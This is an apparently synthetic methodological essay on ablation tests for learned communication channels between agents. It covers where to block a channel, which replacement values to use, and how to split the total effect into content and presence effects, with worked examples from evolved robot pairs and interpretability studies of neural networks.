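# Testing whether a learned communication channel contributes to performance by blocking it

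## What a blocking test asks

A blocking test, also called an ablation, measures how well agents perform when an experimenter stops a communication channel between them, or replaces what it carries, and keeps everything else the same. Researchers mostly use it on agents that evolved or trained together. Such agents often produce signals that nobody designed, and removing a signal is the simplest way to find out whether it matters. The test is easy to run but hard to interpret, because performance can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with communication, and it can hold steady even when the agents communicate.

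### Two agents and a channel

The smallest case has two agents. An agent here is anything with inputs, outputs and a controller between them, such as a wheeled robot or a program that plays a game. The controller is usually a neural network, a set of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. A channel is any route by which one agent's output can reach an agent's input, even if nothing useful travels along it. The sender is the agent that emits a signal, and the receiver is the agent whose input the signal reaches; one agent can be both.

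Designers usually build in a communication channel, but agents can develop others. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what their messages contained. Other agents in the survey had no verbal channel and coordinated by pointing and pushing. Blocking the designed channel leaves channels like these open, so the agents can still communicate.

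Training sets the controllers' weights, through either a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of controllers with random weights, runs each one on the task and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then makes offspring from the best controllers by mixing their weights and adding small random changes. After many generations, the population is usually far better at the task. The fitness score need not measure communication. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, scored pairs of simulated robots only on the share of time they spent over a patch of food. Reinforcement learning adjusts one agent's weights as it acts, making actions that lead to reward more likely and other actions less likely. Under either method, the signals mean nothing at the start. They acquire a meaning only if a way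 of sending them and a way of responding to them happen to improve fitness or reward together.

The experimenter can therefore inspect every weight and still not know what a signal means. In an example from Lazaridou and Baroni, a sender saw two photographs, one of them marked as the target, and emitted a single symbol. The receiver saw the same photographs in random order and had to pick the target, and both agents earned a reward if it did. The photographs showed about 500 kinds of object, but the symbols probably compared shallow visual properties of the two images instead of naming objects such as "dog" or "car". Bouchacourt and Baroni later tested agents trained on this game with blobs of random noise in place of the photographs, and the agents did nearly as well. Lazaridou and Baroni liken decoding such codes to linguistic fieldwork among "an alien race", and a blocking test is attractive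 because it requires no decoding.

### Masking a sensor and severing an appendage

Blocking a channel can lower performance by removing information or by disabling machinery that other behaviour depends on. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether an animal finds its food by sight. Covering its eyes removes visual information but leaves its muscles and sense of balance intact. Cutting off a leg also keeps the animal from its food, but this doesn't show that the leg detects food, because the animal needs its legs to move. The comparison is only an analogy, but it helps guard against assuming that any fall in performance comes from lost information.

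Even in real animals, it is easy to confuse the loss of a signal with other effects of blocking it. Moths use their antennae to smell and to steady their flight. Dahake, Stöckl and colleagues (2018), in *The roles of vision and antennal mechanoreception in hawkmoth flight control*, cut off the flagellum, the long outer part of each antenna, and let the moths feed from a moving artificial flower. In bright light, moths tracked the flower in 82 per cent of trials when intact, 60 per cent without flagella, and 85 per cent with the flagella glued back on. The glue could not reconnect the nerves, but it let the flagellum bend the base of the antenna again, where the moth senses its own motion. An experimenter who had cut the antennae to test the sense of smell would therefore have recorded a failure of flight control.

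In an artificial agent one and the same act, setting an input to zero, can be either kind of block. Imagine two robots in a walled arena, each looking for a charging pad that it can detect only by driving onto it, at which point a floor sensor stops its wheels. Fitness is the share of time on the pad. Each robot sends its partner a number m, either 0 or 1. Each also has a camera that gives b, the angle to the partner, and a wandering routine that supplies a turn w. Two runs of evolution produce two different pairs:

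| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent | 1 on the pad, 0 elsewhere | always 1 |
| Forward speed | 0.5 | 0.5 × m |
| Turn | w + m × b | w |
| Fitness, channel open | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fitness, m set to 0 at the receiver | 0.4 | 0 |

With m at zero, the robots of pair A search alone, as they do anyway until one of them finds the pad. They lose only information. The robots of pair B never move, because the message input has come to control their speed. Fitness therefore falls more in pair B, even though its message never carried any information. If the experimenter had fed pair B a constant 1 instead, the channel would have been just as useless for communication, but fitness would have stayed at 0.4.

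Pair B is hypothetical, but the risk it illustrates is real. Montes-Gonzalez warns that a robot may come to rely on a nearly continuous signal as a constant input, so that removing it disrupts the network for reasons unrelated to information. Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, evolved some agents that needed to hear their own call to keep escaping from a predator. The call is part of these agents' control loop, so blocking it disrupts that loop as well as removing a message.

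The ambiguity is greater where a channel carries continuous numbers rather than separate symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that such a channel makes two agents equivalent to one large network, with the channel as one of its layers. Blocking the channel then means disabling part of a network, which raises a problem already known from research on single networks. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an internal value does damage. Deletion is the loss of information the original value carried, while spoofing is the insertion of false information by the replacement. Spoofing can make the network treat its input as a different input, or in a way it never treated any input in training. Replacing a value with zero can do both kinds of damage, since zero may be highly unusual at that point in the network and so act as a strong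 signal, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes.

Li and Janson also measured how much of the damage comes from spoofing. They disabled components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best possible constant did 11.1 per cent of the damage that replacing it with zero did. Neither constant carries any information about the sentence, so about nine-tenths of the zero's damage came from spoofing. Deletion and spoofing do not correspond exactly to masking and severing. In pair A, a zero means "not on the pad", which is sometimes false, so even a mask that looks clean spoofs a little.

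Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between instructive and permissive brain regions, which *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) traces to work on songbirds. An instructive region supplies information essential to a task. A permissive region doesn't, but suddenly switching it off still ruins performance, for example because another region depends on it to stay at its working level of activity.

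Masking is not always less disruptive than removal. Matsuzaka, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids*, numbed the middle segments of all five arms of brittle stars, which row themselves along the sea floor. The arms kept moving but lost all coordination. The researchers then amputated the arms of one such animal above the numbed part, and the stumps began to row. Numbing the ends of the stumps abolished the coordination again. Apparently the animal needed input from the rhythmic contact of its arms with the floor, and amputation restored that input. The effect of a block depends on how the controller responds to the altered input, which the experimenter cannot infer from the procedure alone.

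### Five meanings of "the channel is used"

A researcher who reports that agents use a channel may mean any of five things, and even a clean blocking test can check only one of them.

| Claim | What it says | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Messages carry information about what the sender observes or does | A statistical link between messages and the sender's observations or actions |
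| Reaction | The message changes what the receiver does | A change of message, with the receiver's other inputs fixed, followed by a change in behaviour |
| Dependence | The finished agents need the channel | A fall in performance under a block that does not itself disrupt the controller |
| Advantage | Agents do better with the channel than without one | A comparison with agents that evolved or trained with no usable channel |
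| Function | The sender produces the signal because of its effect on receivers | New runs in which the signal cannot have that effect, to see whether it still arises |

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, gave the claims about information and reaction their usual names, positive signalling and positive listening. Write m, o and a for the sequences of messages, observations and actions that an agent produces or meets in one episode. The agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or its actions:

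p(m, o) ≠ p(m) p(o), or p(m, a) ≠ p(m) p(a).

For positive listening, let π be the receiver's policy, the rule that turns its inputs into behaviour, let o now be what the receiver observes, and let m be a single message. The receiver shows positive listening if at least one message that another agent can generate makes a difference compared with a message of zeros:

‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where the bars stand for a distance between the courses of behaviour to be expected in the two cases. Lowe and colleagues themselves call both definitions very loose. Pair B shows how loose. Its sender always emits 1, so there is no positive signalling, yet its receiver satisfies the definition of positive listening, because it drives at 1 and stands still at 0. Comparing two messages that the sender really emits removes the anomaly.

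The two properties need separate tests. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of language models that exchange numbers while playing games, notes that structured messages do not by themselves establish communication. In that study, receivers' decisions were significantly associated with other agents' numbers in roughly a third of the testable combinations, while random numbers presented in the same way had no effect beyond chance. An association is still weaker evidence than an intervention, since two agents that respond to the same history of play can seem to respond to each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) accordingly equates positive listening with the causal effect of messages on actions. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard definition but measures positive listening by the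 gain in reward with communication switched on, which is a different quantity because a receiver can change its actions in response to every message without earning more reward.

Performance enters only with dependence and advantage, which differ in what the experimenter subtracts. With F for fitness:

dependence = F(evolved with the channel, channel open) − F(evolved with the channel, channel blocked)

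advantage = F(evolved with the channel, channel open) − F(evolved without a usable channel)

Pair B has a dependence of 0.4 and, if robots that evolved without a channel also reach 0.4 by searching alone, an advantage of zero. Pair A has a dependence of 0.2, but robots without a channel might have evolved a more methodical search and reached 0.55, which would leave an advantage of only 0.05. Mice can similarly depend on a brain region and still be able to do much of a task without it. When Quintana and colleagues silenced the primary visual cortex on a third of trials, the mice became much worse at detecting faint patterns on those trials. When the researchers silenced it for whole sessions, the mice largely recovered by the first full day, but the deficit returned when they went back to occasional silencing. A controller with frozen weights cannot adjust in this way, so to find out what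 agents would have achieved without the channel, one has to evolve or train them afresh without it.

Some recent papers make clear whether they measure how much trained agents rely on communication or how well agents perform when retrained without it. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), which studies teams of agents that plan paths around one another, says that its interventions on trained policies measure what those policies rely on, not how retrained agents would perform. The ablation in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) likewise tests whether a policy optimised with communication still works when communication is removed. *RAVEN* (2026) reports both the return that agents lose without messages at test time and the return of agents retrained without messages.

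To measure how much a channel improves performance, Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without it, because a network trained with the channel may fail on the unfamiliar input that blocking creates, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Training separately avoids this problem, but Lazaridou and Baroni observe that the extra capacity that comes with a channel may help agents learn even if they never use it to communicate. A fairer control therefore keeps the channel's units and connections and makes only its content useless.

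*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) conflates the claims. The experimenters replaced every message between trained agents with 0, on a grid that the agents could see in full, and success fell from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent. They took this as confirmation that the agents actively use the messages to coordinate better. The receiver may well react to the messages, since it moved right 38 per cent of the time after a 0 and 29 per cent after a 1. But blocking measures how much the agents' success depends on the messages, which here was less than one percentage point. It doesn't show whether agents trained without messages would have done just as well.

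A signal's function depends on how the signal came to exist, so testing for it requires evidence from the process that produced the agents, and blocking the channel in finished agents is not enough. Montes-Gonzalez evolved one population with a compass pointing to the food, and signalling died out in it. This fits the view that signalling persisted in the other populations because of the information it gave receivers. In the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues, by contrast, messages still predicted the sender's next action even when the partner had received random messages in their place throughout training, so the link can only have been a by-product.

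## Choosing where to block the channel and what to put in its place

An experimenter running a blocking test first decides where between sender and receiver to stop the message, and what the receiver gets instead. The choice of replacement alone can determine whether performance falls sharply or not at all.

### Where to make the cut

A message leaves the sender's controller, crosses a medium and enters the receiver's controller. The medium may be air, light or, in a simulation, the code that delivers messages. Blocking the channel at any of these three points keeps the message from the receiver, but it may also remove other things.

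Switching off the sender's output removes every effect of signalling, including effects unrelated to the receiver. If signalling uses energy or reduces reward, the sender now avoids that loss, and performance may rise even though the receiver has lost useful information. Lowe and colleagues include such a penalty in the definition of their games, but set it to zero in the experiments. Blocking output can also change what the sender senses and where it goes. A robot that signals with a lamp also lights the floor in front of its own camera, so switching off the lamp changes what it sees. A robot that signals by moving ends up somewhere else when it cannot signal, and a sender that normally hears its own signals no longer hears them.

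When a signal is blocked in the medium, the sender still emits it and still incurs any penalty for doing so. But every receiver loses the message at once, including the sender if its own signal returns by the same route. Outside a simulation, it is also hard to block only the signal, since a screen that hides a robot's lamp also hides the robot.

The most selective place to block the channel is the receiver's input. The sender still emits messages, incurs any penalty for sending them and hears them itself, and other receivers still get them. Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, intervene here in their tests of language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. They replace the message after the sender has finished building it and before it enters the receiver, and they hold fixed the receiver's other context, weights, prompt and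 method of picking words. In one design, the message is a block of rows in the receiver's cache, where a language model stores intermediate results as it reads, and they replace only the rows that came from the sender.

Even this cut affects more than the receiver as an episode goes on. A receiver that misses a message moves differently, so the sender sees something different and sends different messages from then on. Those later changes are part of the channel's contribution to performance. To measure only how the receiver reacts to one message, an experimenter has to look at the receiver's next action.

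A single input can also mix several channels. Each of Nunley's agents has one communication input, which adds the partner's call to the agent's own previous call. Setting that input to zero blocks both. To block only one, the experimenter has to remove it before the two are added. The simulation rounds each call to 0 or 1, so the remaining input is also 0 or 1. The agent received both values during evolution, though perhaps in a different order.

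### What to put in the message's place

Silence is the simplest replacement. If the sender is sometimes silent in normal operation, the receiver has already evolved or learned a response to silence; otherwise, silence is new to it. Experimenters often try to produce silence by writing a zero into the input, but a zero is not silence when it is also an ordinary message, as it is for the robots of pair A.

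Replacing every message with a constant removes all the information in the channel while keeping the receiver's input near its usual level. The constant is usually the mean of the messages that the receiver normally gets. This works well for numbers that vary around a typical value but badly for symbols, because the mean of a series of 0s and 1s may be 0.5, which no sender emits. If a channel has only a few symbols, the experimenter can instead hold the input at each symbol in turn and see which reduces performance least.

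Replacing messages with random values keeps the receiver's input changing. The experimenter draws the values with the same mean and spread as real messages or, for symbols, with the same frequencies. Lowe and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the set of symbols, which matches real messages only if the sender uses every symbol equally often. Drawing each value separately loses the messages' pattern over time, even when the values are well matched, so a call that normally lasts two seconds would flicker on and off instead.

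A real message from another episode keeps these patterns because the sender produced it. The experimenter records the sender's message in one episode and plays it to the receiver in another, which neural network researchers call resampling. The recorded message is unrelated to the current episode, but it may still match the original by chance. With two equally common symbols, half of the replacements match. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which specifies tests for pairs of agents that exchange symbols, prevents this by numbering the symbols and adding a random nonzero offset, wrapping around at the end of the list, so that the symbol always changes. But a replacement that never matches is itself informative. With two symbols, it is always the opposite of the original, so a receiver that relies on messages will do worse than if it guessed.

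The experimenter can also scramble a single feature of the signal. Montes-Gonzalez gave each signal a random direction, so a robot still received its partner's signal but could no longer tell where it came from. If performance falls, the receiver must have been using the direction.

The last option is a message that the receiver generates itself. Zhang and Emu have the receiver produce a message about the same question, through the same interface and with a matched amount of computation. This shows whether the sender contributes anything the receiver could not have worked out alone.

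| Replacement | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Silence or zero | Nothing of the message itself | Content, presence and the usual level of input |
| Mean or other constant | A chosen level of input | Content and all change over time |
| Random values with matched statistics | Average and spread, or the frequency of each symbol | Content, timing and relations between parts of the message |
| Real message from another episode | Form, timing and whatever holds in every episode | What is specific to the present episode |
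| Message with one feature scrambled | All other features | The information in that feature |
| Message generated by the receiver | Form, computation and what the receiver can work out itself | What only the sender can contribute |

### Why a zero can be an unfamiliar input

An input is off-distribution if it is unlike those the controller received during evolution or training. Selection and learning shape a controller's responses only to inputs that occur, so its response to an off-distribution input is arbitrary and may be poor.

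Whether a zero is off-distribution depends on how the channel encodes messages. Montes-Gonzalez's robots receive a signal as four numbers: an indicator that a signal has arrived, the sine and cosine of its bearing, and its strength. All four are zero when no signal arrives, so zeros are in-distribution, at least for a robot whose partner is sometimes silent. Replacing a signal with the mean values would be off-distribution if signals come equally from all directions, because the sine and cosine would both average zero. No real signal has zero for both, since their squares always add up to 1. Using a random bearing instead avoids this problem.

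Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured how misleading it can be to replace values with zeros. They studied networks that process an image as a set of vectors, most of which represent patches of the image. A few extra vectors, called registers, represent no particular patch and take up information about the whole image. In one of these networks, DINOv3, setting the registers to zero cut image classification accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 or 62.1 per cent when the researchers instead used the registers' mean values, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images. Classification therefore depended on having register-like values in place, but not on the information the registers held about the particular image.

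Two of their checks are worth copying. First, they confirmed that the harmless replacements changed the network's internal state. The change was tiny in DINOv3, so the better evidence comes from DINOv2, where the replacements changed the patch vectors more and accuracy still moved by at most half a point. Second, they showed that replacing a vector with its mean can detect the loss of content that the network depends on. When they did this to the vector that summarises the image for classification, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, which is chance.

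### How far the choice changes the result

Li and Janson argue for a replacement that they call optimal ablation: the constant that does the least damage. Their reasoning carries over to channels. Let F(c) be average performance when the receiver gets the constant c in every episode. A replacement drawn at random, without regard to the episode, delivers each value c with some probability p(c), so its average performance is

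Σ p(c) F(c).

This is a weighted average of the values F(c), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The best constant therefore gives the smallest loss of any replacement that carries no information about the episode. If another such replacement causes a larger loss, the extra loss comes from spoofing. This argument holds for one message per episode. When the receiver gets a stream of messages, the best constant becomes the best fixed stream, whose messages may vary over time.

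Li and Janson found that, for the median component of GPT-2-small, replacing its output with the best constant did 33.0 per cent as much damage as using the mean and 17.7 per cent as much as using a resampled value. Resampling did more damage than the mean even though resampled values are ones the component actually produces. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. In its prompts, a resampled value came from a prompt with the opposite answer half the time, so it could push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas a mean favours neither answer. Resampling did more damage than the mean when the replaced parts carried evidence about the answer, but not when they didn't.

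The same study shows that the source of the replacement must be chosen as carefully as its type. At first the researchers took replacement values either by averaging over prompts with different sets of labels or by resampling from whichever prompt came next. When they restricted both methods to prompts of the same kind, one result reversed, and one model's score on a test fell from +0.49 to −0.28. In a test on robots, borrowed messages should likewise come from episodes with the same arena and kind of partner.

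The choice between zeros and means made little difference in two other studies. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling the five components most important for a set of arithmetic word problems lowered accuracy by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 points with means, while disabling five random components lowered it by about 6 points. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) disabled sets of components and reached the same conclusions with zeros as with means. They also compared each set with a random one of the same size and make-up, because removing any part of a network reduces its capacity.

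The choice of replacement value seems to matter more when the experimenter replaces more of the system. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zeros, means and resampled values gave results within seven points of each other when the researchers replaced only the components they thought necessary for a prediction. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that zeros always exaggerate the damage.

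Small effects can also depend on the replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes sub-networks that did slightly better on the kind of input from which the researchers had extracted them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling and in none with means, and it vanished with zeros. Rankings of components can depend on the replacement too. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking components by the damage from disabling each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. A ranking that also allowed for components taking over from one another scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four replacements tested.

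Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, devised a way to separate the effect of losing content from the effect of disturbing the network. They computed how much each number in a component's output changes when it is replaced by its mean, shuffled those changes among the numbers, and applied the shuffled changes instead. The shuffled disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the component computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier, the real and shuffled changes did almost equal damage, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. However, removing a component lowered performance by only 0.34 points on average, so there was little damage to explain. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real changes did up to 4.2 points more damage than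 the shuffled ones, which shows that the method can detect content. The same control would work for a channel that carries many continuous numbers, but not for one that carries a single bit, because there is nothing to shuffle.

### Separating content from presence

Silence and a message from another episode answer different questions, and together they divide the effect of a channel into two parts. Let F(own) be average performance with the sender's real message, F(none) with no message, and F(other) with a message from another episode. Then

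total effect = F(own) − F(none)

content effect = F(own) − F(other)

presence effect = F(other) − F(none).

Adding the content effect to the presence effect cancels F(other), which leaves

total effect = content effect + presence effect.

Zhang and Emu build their tests on this identity, which holds however the receiver works, as long as all three averages cover the same episodes.

Suppose food lies behind one of two doors, each equally often. The sender names the right door in 90 per cent of episodes, and the receiver always follows the message. A message taken from another episode names the right door half the time. One receiver has a weak sensor, which it uses when no message arrives and which finds the right door in 70 per cent of episodes. Another has no sensor and stays where it is until a message comes.

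| | Receiver with a sensor | Receiver that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Own message | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Message from another episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No message | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total effect | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Content effect | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Presence effect | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The content effect is the same for both receivers, but the total effects differ greatly. For the receiver with a sensor, an irrelevant message is worse than none, because the receiver follows it and ignores the sensor. For the receiver that waits, any message helps because it starts the robot moving. If the sensor were right in 90 per cent of episodes, the total effect would be zero, and a test that only silenced the channel would miss both its parts. Zhang and Emu found such a near-zero total in one of their tests.

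How the total effect splits into content and presence effects depends on the replacement message. Suppose the experimenter always names the door that the sender did not name. Performance falls to 0.1, so the content effect doubles to 0.8 for both receivers, and the presence effect becomes −0.6 for the receiver with a sensor and 0.1 for the one that waits. The agents and the total effects stay the same. For the receiver with a sensor, losing the message lowers performance by 0.2, and being misled lowers it by a further 0.2 if the message is borrowed or 0.6 if it is the opposite one. A content effect therefore measures how much better the true message is than one particular false one, not how much information the message carries. It means little unless the experimenter states the replacement.

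*Beyond Importance* (2026) makes a related comparison inside GPT-2-small, between swapping in a value from another input and deleting the value. For both groups of components it focuses on, swapping had a larger effect than deleting, whether the deleted value was replaced with zero or with a mean. The direction of such a comparison may therefore vary less than its size.

The presence effect can also include the effect of information in the messages. If the food is usually behind the left door, messages from other episodes will usually indicate the left door, and a receiver that follows them will do better than chance. Zhang and Emu therefore also use messages from a different set of test questions, to measure how much of the effect comes from content shared by all questions in a set. With robots, the equivalent would be a recording from a different arena.

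A message that the receiver generates itself divides the content effect again:

content effect = (F(self) − F(other)) + (F(own) − F(self)).

The receiver with a sensor would score 0.7 if it turned its own reading into a message. Of the content effect of 0.4, 0.2 would then come from information the receiver already had, and the other 0.2 from what the sender adds.

### Blocking finished agents or training new ones

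All these replacements are made after training, so they measure how much the agents depend on the channel. Measuring the advantage of having a channel requires training new agents without a usable one. Lowe and colleagues recommend this comparison because it doesn't give agents unfamiliar input. They also point out that agents without a channel may earn a similar reward by settling on a convention, such as always keeping to the left. Equal scores therefore don't show that the agents with a channel ignore it.

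Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. In Montes-Gonzalez's simulations, one run of evolution takes about six hours. A minute-long episode takes about three seconds to compute, so a blocking test of 100 episodes takes about five minutes per condition. This difference largely explains why so many studies block the channel without retraining.

Retraining is also open to Lazaridou and Baroni's objection that a channel adds capacity as well as communication. Montes-Gonzalez's network has 1,768 adjustable parameters. Without the four inputs for the signal and the output that emits it, the same design would have 1,530, about 13 per cent fewer. If the smaller network did worse, the missing parameters might be the reason.

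A third group, trained with the full channel but with every message scrambled on the way, answers the objection. The advantage then divides just as the effect of a message did:

F(real) − F(no channel) = (F(real) − F(scrambled)) + (F(scrambled) − F(no channel)).

The first difference on the right is the benefit of communication, and the second is the effect of the extra machinery. Lowe and colleagues trained a scrambled group like this, but for a different purpose.

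If the channel is scrambled, each agent should get its own random symbols. If both agents receive the same symbol, they can use it like a coin toss that both can see ("heads, we both go left") and coordinate through the channel without telling each other anything. Random input may also hold back learning, because the agents have to learn to ignore it, and this would exaggerate the benefit of real communication. Training another group with a constant in the channel would help to show whether that happens, although a constant input makes less use of the extra connections.

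### A basic protocol

Every condition should use the same episodes, with the same starting positions and the same random numbers. The experimenter then subtracts the blocked score from the open score within each episode. For scores X and Y, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across episodes. If the conditions use different, independent episodes, the variance of the difference between scores is 0.08. If they share episodes and the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.016, so a fifth as many episodes give the same precision. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* requires its matched and mismatched conditions to share every random draw, including those after the intervention. When the replacement is random, one draw may be unusually harmful. Zhang and Emu use four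 borrowed messages for each question and average the results before comparing conditions.

The test episodes should be new. Montes-Gonzalez's algorithm picked the best robots of each generation on only six episodes, so their scores were partly luck. He therefore used 12 other episodes to choose a champion from the best robots of the last ten generations, then tested it on 100 more. Means, best constants and borrowed messages should also come from episodes outside the test. Kousar and Zia took their means from 256 of their test images, but when they repeated the analysis without any image used to prepare a replacement, no effect changed by more than 0.024 points.

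Before the main test, it helps to check the code that replaces messages by trying replacements whose effect is known. Replacing a message with itself should change nothing. Zhang and Emu require this of their code, and also require that swapping one message for another has no effect once the receiver's access to messages is masked.

A hundred episodes with one pair of robots provide strong evidence about that pair but little about what evolution usually produces. For that, the experimenter needs several independent runs, each from a different random start, and has to count runs instead of episodes, including the runs that went badly. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* keeps all its trained runs in the main analysis, including those that moved on to the next stage of training only because time ran out. Nunley analysed the 112 agents with perfect fitness from more than 2,000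 runs, so his percentages describe successful agents, not the typical result of evolution.

Finally, the experimenter should write down the outcome measure, the replacements and the rule for interpreting the result before seeing the data. With half a dozen replacements available, it is easy to find one that gives a striking number. The rule should also cover awkward cases. Zhang and Emu, for example, score a reply with no readable answer as wrong instead of dropping it. After a pilot study but before the main runs, Kousar and Zia chose the largest difference they would treat as negligible. They later added a second threshold at reviewers' request, and tell readers to treat it as descriptive only.

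## Reading a fall in performance: a worked example with evolved robots

Montes-Gonzalez evolved controllers for simulated pairs of e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots, and then tested the pairs with their signal blocked in two ways. Different runs evolved different solutions to the same task, so the same block affects some pairs differently from others, and for some pairs the size of the fall in performance is misleading.

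### The task and the tests

The arena contains one patch of food, and a robot can sense the food only while on top of it. At every control step, a robot can emit a one-bit signal, and its partner perceives the direction the signal comes from. The bit carries little information, but the partner can use the direction to find the signaling robot. If robots signal only while on the food, the partner can also find the food this way.

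A recurrent neural network, which keeps some memory of earlier inputs, controls each robot. Fitness is the share of time spent on the food. An episode in the small arena lasts a minute, so a difference of 0.1 in fitness equals six seconds per robot.

Montes-Gonzalez took one champion from each run and tested it in the same 100 episodes under three conditions. In the normal condition, signals arrived as they had during evolution. In the off condition, no signals arrived, and in the random condition, they arrived from a random direction. He also recorded, over 30 episodes, how often the robots signalled on and off the food.

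In some robots, the network shared control with innate reflexes, such as avoiding obstacles. Montes-Gonzalez calls this arrangement EASA, for Embedded Action Selection Architecture. In the "evolved" version, evolution set the priorities among the reflexes and the network; in the "safe" and "eat" versions, he set them by hand. The robots in the last row had a compass that pointed to the food.

| Pair (small arena) | Signals on food | Signals off food | Normal | Off | Random direction |
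|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, run 1: referential | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| Network alone, run 2: silent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| Network alone, run 3: beacon | 82.5% | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |
| EASA evolved, run 1 | 94.5% | 3.8% | 0.362 | 0.300 | 0.281 |
| EASA evolved, run 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| EASA evolved, run 3 | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.369 | 0.374 | 0.375 |
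| EASA safe | 97.1% | 16.4% | 0.257 | 0.268 | 0.195 |
| EASA eat | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.336 | 0.350 | 0.347 |
| Network with compass | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.928 |

### A fall that is easy to read

In run 1 the signal means "I am on the food", so Montes-Gonzalez calls it referential. Switching it off lowered fitness by 0.128, or 7.7 seconds per robot. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the signal had no effect, is 1 × 10⁻⁷. The share of episodes in which both robots were on the food fell from 86 to 53 per cent.

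The off condition is a fair test of this pair. A robot that is not on the food is silent 98.7 per cent of the time, so during evolution every receiver spent long stretches without a signal while its partner was still searching. Turning the signal off is therefore close to masking a sensor, because the receiver gets the same input as it would from a partner that has found nothing, and it carries on searching.

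A random direction lowers fitness by 0.107 more than silence does. The receiver probably follows the false direction instead of searching, like the receiver with a sensor in the two-door example, so the full fall of 0.235 from normal to random includes the harm from being misled. The fall still shows that the receiver uses the direction to steer.

The robots in run 2's silent pair practically never signal, yet the pair's three scores differ by up to 0.008. In the EASA eat pair, which signals in 0.6 per cent of the steps off the food, switching the signal off raised fitness by 0.014. Either a few rare signals or some remaining randomness in the simulation must account for these differences, since one slightly different turn early on can change the rest of an episode. Differences of about 0.01 in this table therefore deserve little weight.

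### The beacon

Fitness falls the most for the pair in run 3 when its signal is off, from 0.600 to 0.103, but this is also the least trustworthy figure.

These robots signal nearly all the time off the food and interrupt the signal now and then on it. If they spend 60 per cent of their time on the food, as their fitness implies, the signal is on in

0.6 × 0.825 + 0.4 × 0.998 ≈ 0.89

of all steps, and about 99 per cent of the silent steps come from a robot on the food. So while both robots are searching, each of them receives an almost unbroken signal. The off condition replaces it with unbroken silence, which the network hardly ever met during evolution, so the robots may be missing a constant input, as those of pair B were.

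The score is low enough to make this plausible. The silent pair, whose robots search alone, reaches 0.57, and the blocked beacon pair does less than a fifth as well. The beacon pair may never have evolved a decent search without the signal, or the missing input may have disrupted its controller, but the off condition doesn't show which.

The random condition helps because it keeps the input switched on. Fitness is then 0.203, better than with silence but still far below normal. The earlier division of a total effect into content and presence works here too, with a signal from a random direction in place of a message from another episode:

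| Pair | Total effect (normal − off) | Direction effect (normal − random) | Presence effect (random − off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | 0.128 | 0.235 | −0.107 |
| Beacon | 0.497 | 0.397 | 0.100 |
| EASA safe | −0.011 | 0.062 | −0.073 |

For the beacon pair, about a fifth of the total effect disappears once signals arrive again, even though their directions are useless. Montes-Gonzalez concludes from the remaining fall that the receiver uses the direction, which seems right. But 0.397 doesn't cleanly measure lost information either, because a robot that steers by an almost constant signal gets a wrong direction almost constantly. If the direction also changes at every step, it jumps in ways no moving partner could produce, so the input is off-distribution again.

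Two further conditions would help. One would replay directions recorded in another episode, which would be wrong but would change smoothly. The other would keep the signal always on and coming from the partner's true direction, to test the bit itself. If fitness then stayed near 0.600, the robots would need to know only where their partner is, and the interruptions over the food would not contribute to their success.

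### A signal that robots follow without gain

An experimenter who had only the off condition could easily conclude, wrongly, that the receiver in the EASA safe pair ignores the signal. The pair scores 0.257 with the signal and 0.268 without it, a difference no larger than those in pairs that hardly signal.

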